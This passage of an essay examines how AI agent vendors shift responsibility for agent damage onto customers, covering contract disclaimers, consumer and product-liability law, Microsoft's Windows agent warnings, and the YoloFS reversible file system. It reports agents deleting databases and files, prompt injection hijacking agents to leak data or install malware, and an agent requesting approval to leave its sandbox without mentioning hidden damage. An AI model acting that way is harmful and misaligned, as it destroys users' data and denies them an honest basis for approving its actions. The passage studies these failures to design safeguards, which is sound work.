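These terms seem to be fairly typical. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that suppliers usually provide software "as is", exclude loss of data and limit their liability to the customer's fees. It lists a coding agent deleting a database among the losses that customers would struggle to recover. It adds that the customer may bear the whole loss even after configuring the agent correctly, and that many contracts give the customer no right to see the agent's logs. A company can therefore be responsible for a deletion that it has no means of explaining. The firm advises clients on renegotiating such contracts and doesn't say how many it reviewed, but Docker's agreement closely fits its description.

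Some vendors keep more of the risk. According to PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, the data company Splunk appears to remain liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence or misconduct. The bank JPMorgan Chase, by contrast, holds people responsible for agents they use on its services, even when an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". PromptArmor sells alerts about changes to terms like these, so it has a reason to make the changes sound alarming.

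A contract term could reduce risk indirectly if a customer who expects to bear the loss buys better backups. But the person who manages the backups would have to read the contract, and even then couldn't learn from Docker's disclaimer which data was in danger.

### A rule that vendors can't disclaim

Forty-nine US states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which protects people from some mistakes in automated transactions. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system can cancel the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly and can't keep the benefit of the transaction. The parties can't waive this rule by agreement.

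Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, apply the rule to AI shopping agents. In one of their examples, an agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They argue that the customer could reverse the purchase if the agent offered no way to catch the mistake, even if its provider's terms put all responsibility on the customer. They acknowledge that courts have hardly tested these provisions.

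This reading may stretch the Act. Section 10 covers a person's own error in dealing with somebody else's system. That fits a shopper who types the wrong quantity on a seller's website better than an agent that misreads its owner's instructions. The rule also protects only individuals, and its only remedy is to cancel the transaction. Cancelling can send 99 mugs back to the seller, but it can't restore a deleted database.

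The rule is more useful as a model because it requires a company to build in a step where the user can catch a mistake, rather than just warn people that mistakes happen.

### Microsoft's warning about Windows agents

In October 2025 Microsoft announced an experimental feature that lets AI agents work with a person's files and apps in Windows 11, and described its plans for protecting users in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The next month it began offering the feature to people who test early versions of Windows. Each agent gets its own account and a separate desktop, so it can work in the background.

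Microsoft warned on its support page for a new Windows AI feature that AI models may "hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs", and that instructions hidden in a document could take over an agent and make it leak data or install malware. It advised people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", as quoted at the time in It's FOSS's *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware*.

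Critics thought this protected Microsoft better than its users. PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* asked how an ordinary person could judge the chance of a successful attack, and accused Microsoft of "shunting the responsibility onto users, for now". The first point is hard to rebut, since even Google's much simpler rewritten browser warning did little to improve people's understanding. Someone who enabled the Windows feature without understanding it would have gone against Microsoft's advice, and Microsoft could point to that if something went wrong.

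Microsoft had some good answers. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* reported that Microsoft left it off because of the risk. This default protects people who never read the warning. Microsoft also described the feature as a preview and promised finer controls before general release.

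Having Windows 11's AI agent feature off by default did not protect people once it was turned on. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) found that turning it on gave agents read and write access to personal folders. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's new agentic AI features introduce new security risks* pointed out that when an administrator turned it on, it was on for everyone who used the computer. On a shared family computer, one parent could read the warning and accept the risk for everyone else's files.

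After Windows Latest asked about this, Microsoft updated the support page on 5 December. Newer test versions of Windows ask for consent before an agent opens files in six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), users can choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow" for each agent. The permission covers all six folders or none, which Windows Latest criticised in *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025). A user who wants an agent to sort holiday photos must also give it access to their documents. Agents can also open any folder that every account on the computer can open, whatever the user chooses.

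Microsoft has also softened the page's original sentence and now recommends that people read the information and understand the implications of enabling an agent. The new wording is no easier to act on than the old, but the consent control lets a user keep one agent out of their files while still using another.

Before people turned the feature on, Microsoft showed them a dialog box that improved on the support page by naming the folders that its assistant, Copilot, could work with. Readers could then have copied important files to a separate drive first. The box also warned that the feature might affect the "performance or security of your device", which was too vague to help in this way.

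### A warning doesn't replace a safe design

American law also limits how far a warning can protect a seller. In 1970 Leslie Uloth, a labourer for the town of Amesbury, Massachusetts, filled in for a sick colleague on a rubbish truck. A steel blade at the back swept the rubbish inside, shearing past the edge of the loading area. About ten minutes into the job, Uloth started the blade. When the engine grew louder and the truck moved a little, he thought it was leaving and jumped onto the rear step. He slipped, and the blade cut off his foot.

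In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (Abrams, 1978), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a jury's verdict that the companies that made a machine had designed it negligently, even though the jury found that they weren't negligent in failing to warn of its danger. The companies argued that a designer's main duty is to warn, and that this danger was too obvious to need a warning. Abrams reasoned that a worker may have to use a dangerous machine or lose the job, and that a warning doesn't prevent injuries from "instinctual reactions, momentary inadvertence, or forgetfulness".

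Under the rule in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (1978), a claimant can take a case to a jury by showing that an available design change would have reduced the risk without undue cost or interference with the machine's performance. A federal appeals court cited the decision as authority in 2026.

Comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) also calls for a safer design, when one is reasonable, instead of a warning that would leave a significant part of the risk in place. If no safer design is reasonable, adequate warnings will normally be enough.

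An older rule, comment j to section 402A of the previous Restatement, favours sellers. It allows them to assume that people will read and heed a warning, and says a product is not defective if it is safe for anyone who follows the warning. Moore and Lewis (2021), in *Remove Child Before Washing*, describe how this rule defeated a claim against a jet ski maker in *Hickerson v. Yamaha*. A federal appeals court had to predict South Carolina law, and concluded from earlier state decisions that an adequate warning protects a manufacturer even if its design is flawed. Moore and Lewis think the court overlooked a later ruling in which the state's highest court had adopted the newer Restatement's test for design defects.

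FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a case in which the Texas Supreme Court chose the newer rule. A man put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim even though he had seen a prominent warning with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing someone into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. He argued that the manufacturer should have used a safer design, as its competitors already did, and he won. Under comment j he would probably have lost, because the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the warning.

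Railway would be in a difficult position under the newer rule, because a clearer warning on the token page wouldn't necessarily have excused it for leaving the 48-hour delay out of its API. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair as proof of fault, so the delay that Railway added to the API after the PocketOS deletion might not count against it. But PocketOS could point to the dashboard, which already had the delay before the deletion.

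These cases all concern physical injuries, so a customer who lost only data would first have to overcome the economic loss rule. In many disputes between businesses, the contract will determine the outcome before a court considers the design.

### How disclosing affects the discloser

A disclosure can also change the behaviour of whoever makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. Each person had an adviser who had seen the jar up close, and some of the advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the person they advised knew about this conflict of interest. People who knew allowed for the exaggeration, but not enough, and did worse than people who didn't know about the conflict.

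The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers may have expected the other person to discount their advice and exaggerated to make up for it, or they may have felt no longer responsible for someone who had been warned. The three researchers found similar effects in further experiments in 2011.

The second reason could apply to an agent vendor whose contract makes customers responsible for every deletion. Its engineers might feel less pressure to add an undo feature. No experiment has tested this, and a software company differs from a student giving advice about a jar of coins. A vendor can also lose customers when its agent deletes their files, whatever the contract says.

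Disclosure can lead people to remove a problem, rather than shift the blame for it, when they have the power to remove it. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more of them refused it if they would have to disclose it. A vendor that had to print "Sandbox: off" beside its price might likewise prefer to turn the sandbox on. A disclaimer doesn't give the vendor that incentive, because the wording can stay the same after the product improves.

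### Who gets blamed

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people take the blame for failures in automated systems that they only partly controlled. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

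Approval prompts can put users in a similar position. A prompt that shows "python3 setup.py" displays the command but not its effects, much as the light displayed a signal but not the position of the valve. If the script deletes a folder, the vendor's records will show that the user approved the command, but not that the user had no practical way of knowing what it would do. Docker's agreement goes further, because the customer accepts responsibility for the agent's actions before the agent has done anything.

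### Making the damage reversible

Engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard first, then to guard against it, and to rely on a warning only when they can do neither. Moore and Lewis give the example of a circular saw, whose maker would be unwise to replace the blade guard with a warning sticker. Zhong and colleagues built a comparable safeguard for an agent that edits files.

YoloFS is a file system that sits between the agent and the computer's real files. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its own changes and can keep working. After each command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and accepts or discards them, because the agent can't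 accept its own changes.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one task, a tool meant to format code also deleted documentation. The table shows the results for four ordinary agents and for Claude Code running on YoloFS.

| Agent | Real files damaged | Asked the user first | Failed to run the command | Damage held back for review or undone |
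|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Codex looks safe in the table, but when it prompted users to approve running the command outside the sandbox, it didn't mention the hidden damage. A user who trusted the command would have had little reason to refuse.

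With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of the 11 tasks, without being told to look for it. In the other three, it accepted the changes. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent treated this as normal. The deletion had not yet affected the original files, but a user would have had to spot it in the final review.

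YoloFS's protection didn't depend on extra prompts. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It asked the user for permission an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without. Codex without YoloFS also averaged 0.4 requests per task, with a 100% success rate.

The system's own designers ran this experiment, on projects of only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a project with thousands of files, the agent or the user might overlook one deletion in a long list of changes. The experiment also had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many people would have caught the last three cases.

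YoloFS can't undo everything. Once an agent has read a password and sent it elsewhere, nobody can undo the leak, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files that no rule covers yet. It also protects only files on the computer. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume went to Railway's servers, where YoloFS would have had no control over it. Railway would have needed its own delay or undo feature.

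A vendor with such a system would still need to disclose these limits, but could do so briefly: "You can undo changes to files on this computer, but not changes to online services." Without the system, the vendor would have to warn users about every script that might delete something, which it couldn't do because it has never seen most of those scripts.

### What only the deployer knows

Vendors have a reasonable case for leaving part of the risk with customers. Docker's agreement makes the customer responsible for choosing which folders and network addresses an agent may use, and for managing keys and credentials. Docker can't tell which folder holds the only copy of a company's accounts or whether last night's backup worked, but the customer can find out and can usually protect the data more cheaply.

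The price of the product matters too. A vendor that charges a small company a few hundred dollars a year can't insure a database worth millions. If it had to, customers who kept good backups would pay more to cover those who didn't.

This argument justifies only part of Docker's disclaimer. A customer can limit a token or test a backup, but it can't repair a fault in the vendor's sandbox or prepare for a specific action that nobody could foresee. Clifford Chance makes the related point that the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves within the customer's permissions, while the customer bears the legal consequences.

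A fairer contract would assign each risk to the party that can reduce it. The customer would be responsible for the credentials it supplied and the backups it kept, and the vendor for safeguards that didn't work as it described. Splunk's terms, as PromptArmor summarises them, are closer to this than Docker's. They make customers responsible for reviewing the agent's actions, but Splunk is still responsible for defects in its product.

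The vendors' argument also gives them a reason to disclose more. If only the deployer can check its backups and credentials, the vendor should tell the deployer which ones to check.

### A test for blame-shifting

Four questions help to separate a disclosure that lowers risk from one that only moves responsibility:

1. Does it name something the reader can act on?
2. Does it arrive before the choice it concerns?
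3. Does it cost little to follow?
4. Has anyone measured its effect on what people do or lose?

The person who reads the disclosure should also be the person who makes the choice. The Windows warning reached the administrator in time, but not the other people whose files the agent could open.

The table applies the questions to Docker's disclaimer, a general warning from Microsoft, and the preview of reach proposed for the trial with real deployers. The warning is from Microsoft's *Copilot Web Actions*, a feature that lets Copilot do things on websites. It lists ways the agent can go wrong, then advises, "Always monitor its behavior closely."

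| Question | Docker's disclaimer | Microsoft's general warning | Preview of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to act on? | No | Partly | Yes, a specific token or backup |
| Before the choice? | Before purchase, if the right person reads it | Yes, if the user reads the page first | Yes, before the agent connects |
| Cheap to follow? | Nothing to follow | No | Often |
| Measured effect? | None known | None known | Not yet tested |

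Docker's disclaimer fails at the first question. A customer who reads it carefully can refuse to buy the product or try to negotiate, but learns nothing about how to use it more safely. The separate term on folders and credentials is more useful because it identifies the settings to check. It would be better still if Docker listed what those settings allowed by default.

Following the instruction in Microsoft's warning would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, because someone who has to watch every step of a restaurant booking might as well make the booking. Anthropic's study of professional testers also gives little reason to expect that people who watch will catch the dangerous step. In the next sentence, Microsoft gives the more practical advice to take special care with email and banking. A user can easily follow that by keeping the agent out of those accounts.

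The preview does best on the first two questions. How hard it is to act on depends on the cloud provider. Crane could have moved his token off the agent's machine fairly easily, but he could have replaced it with a safer one only if Railway had offered one that suited the job.

The fourth question, whether the disclosure has been tested, is the hardest to satisfy. A disclosure that gives customers nothing to act on can hardly make anyone safer, but an untested preview may still work very well. Until someone runs the trial, a vendor shouldn't advertise the preview as a proven safeguard or use it as an excuse to leave out an undo feature.

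A preview that worked would also shift responsibility to the customer. If a customer saw that one of its tokens could delete its only database, and could easily replace the token but didn't, it would deserve much of the blame for the loss.
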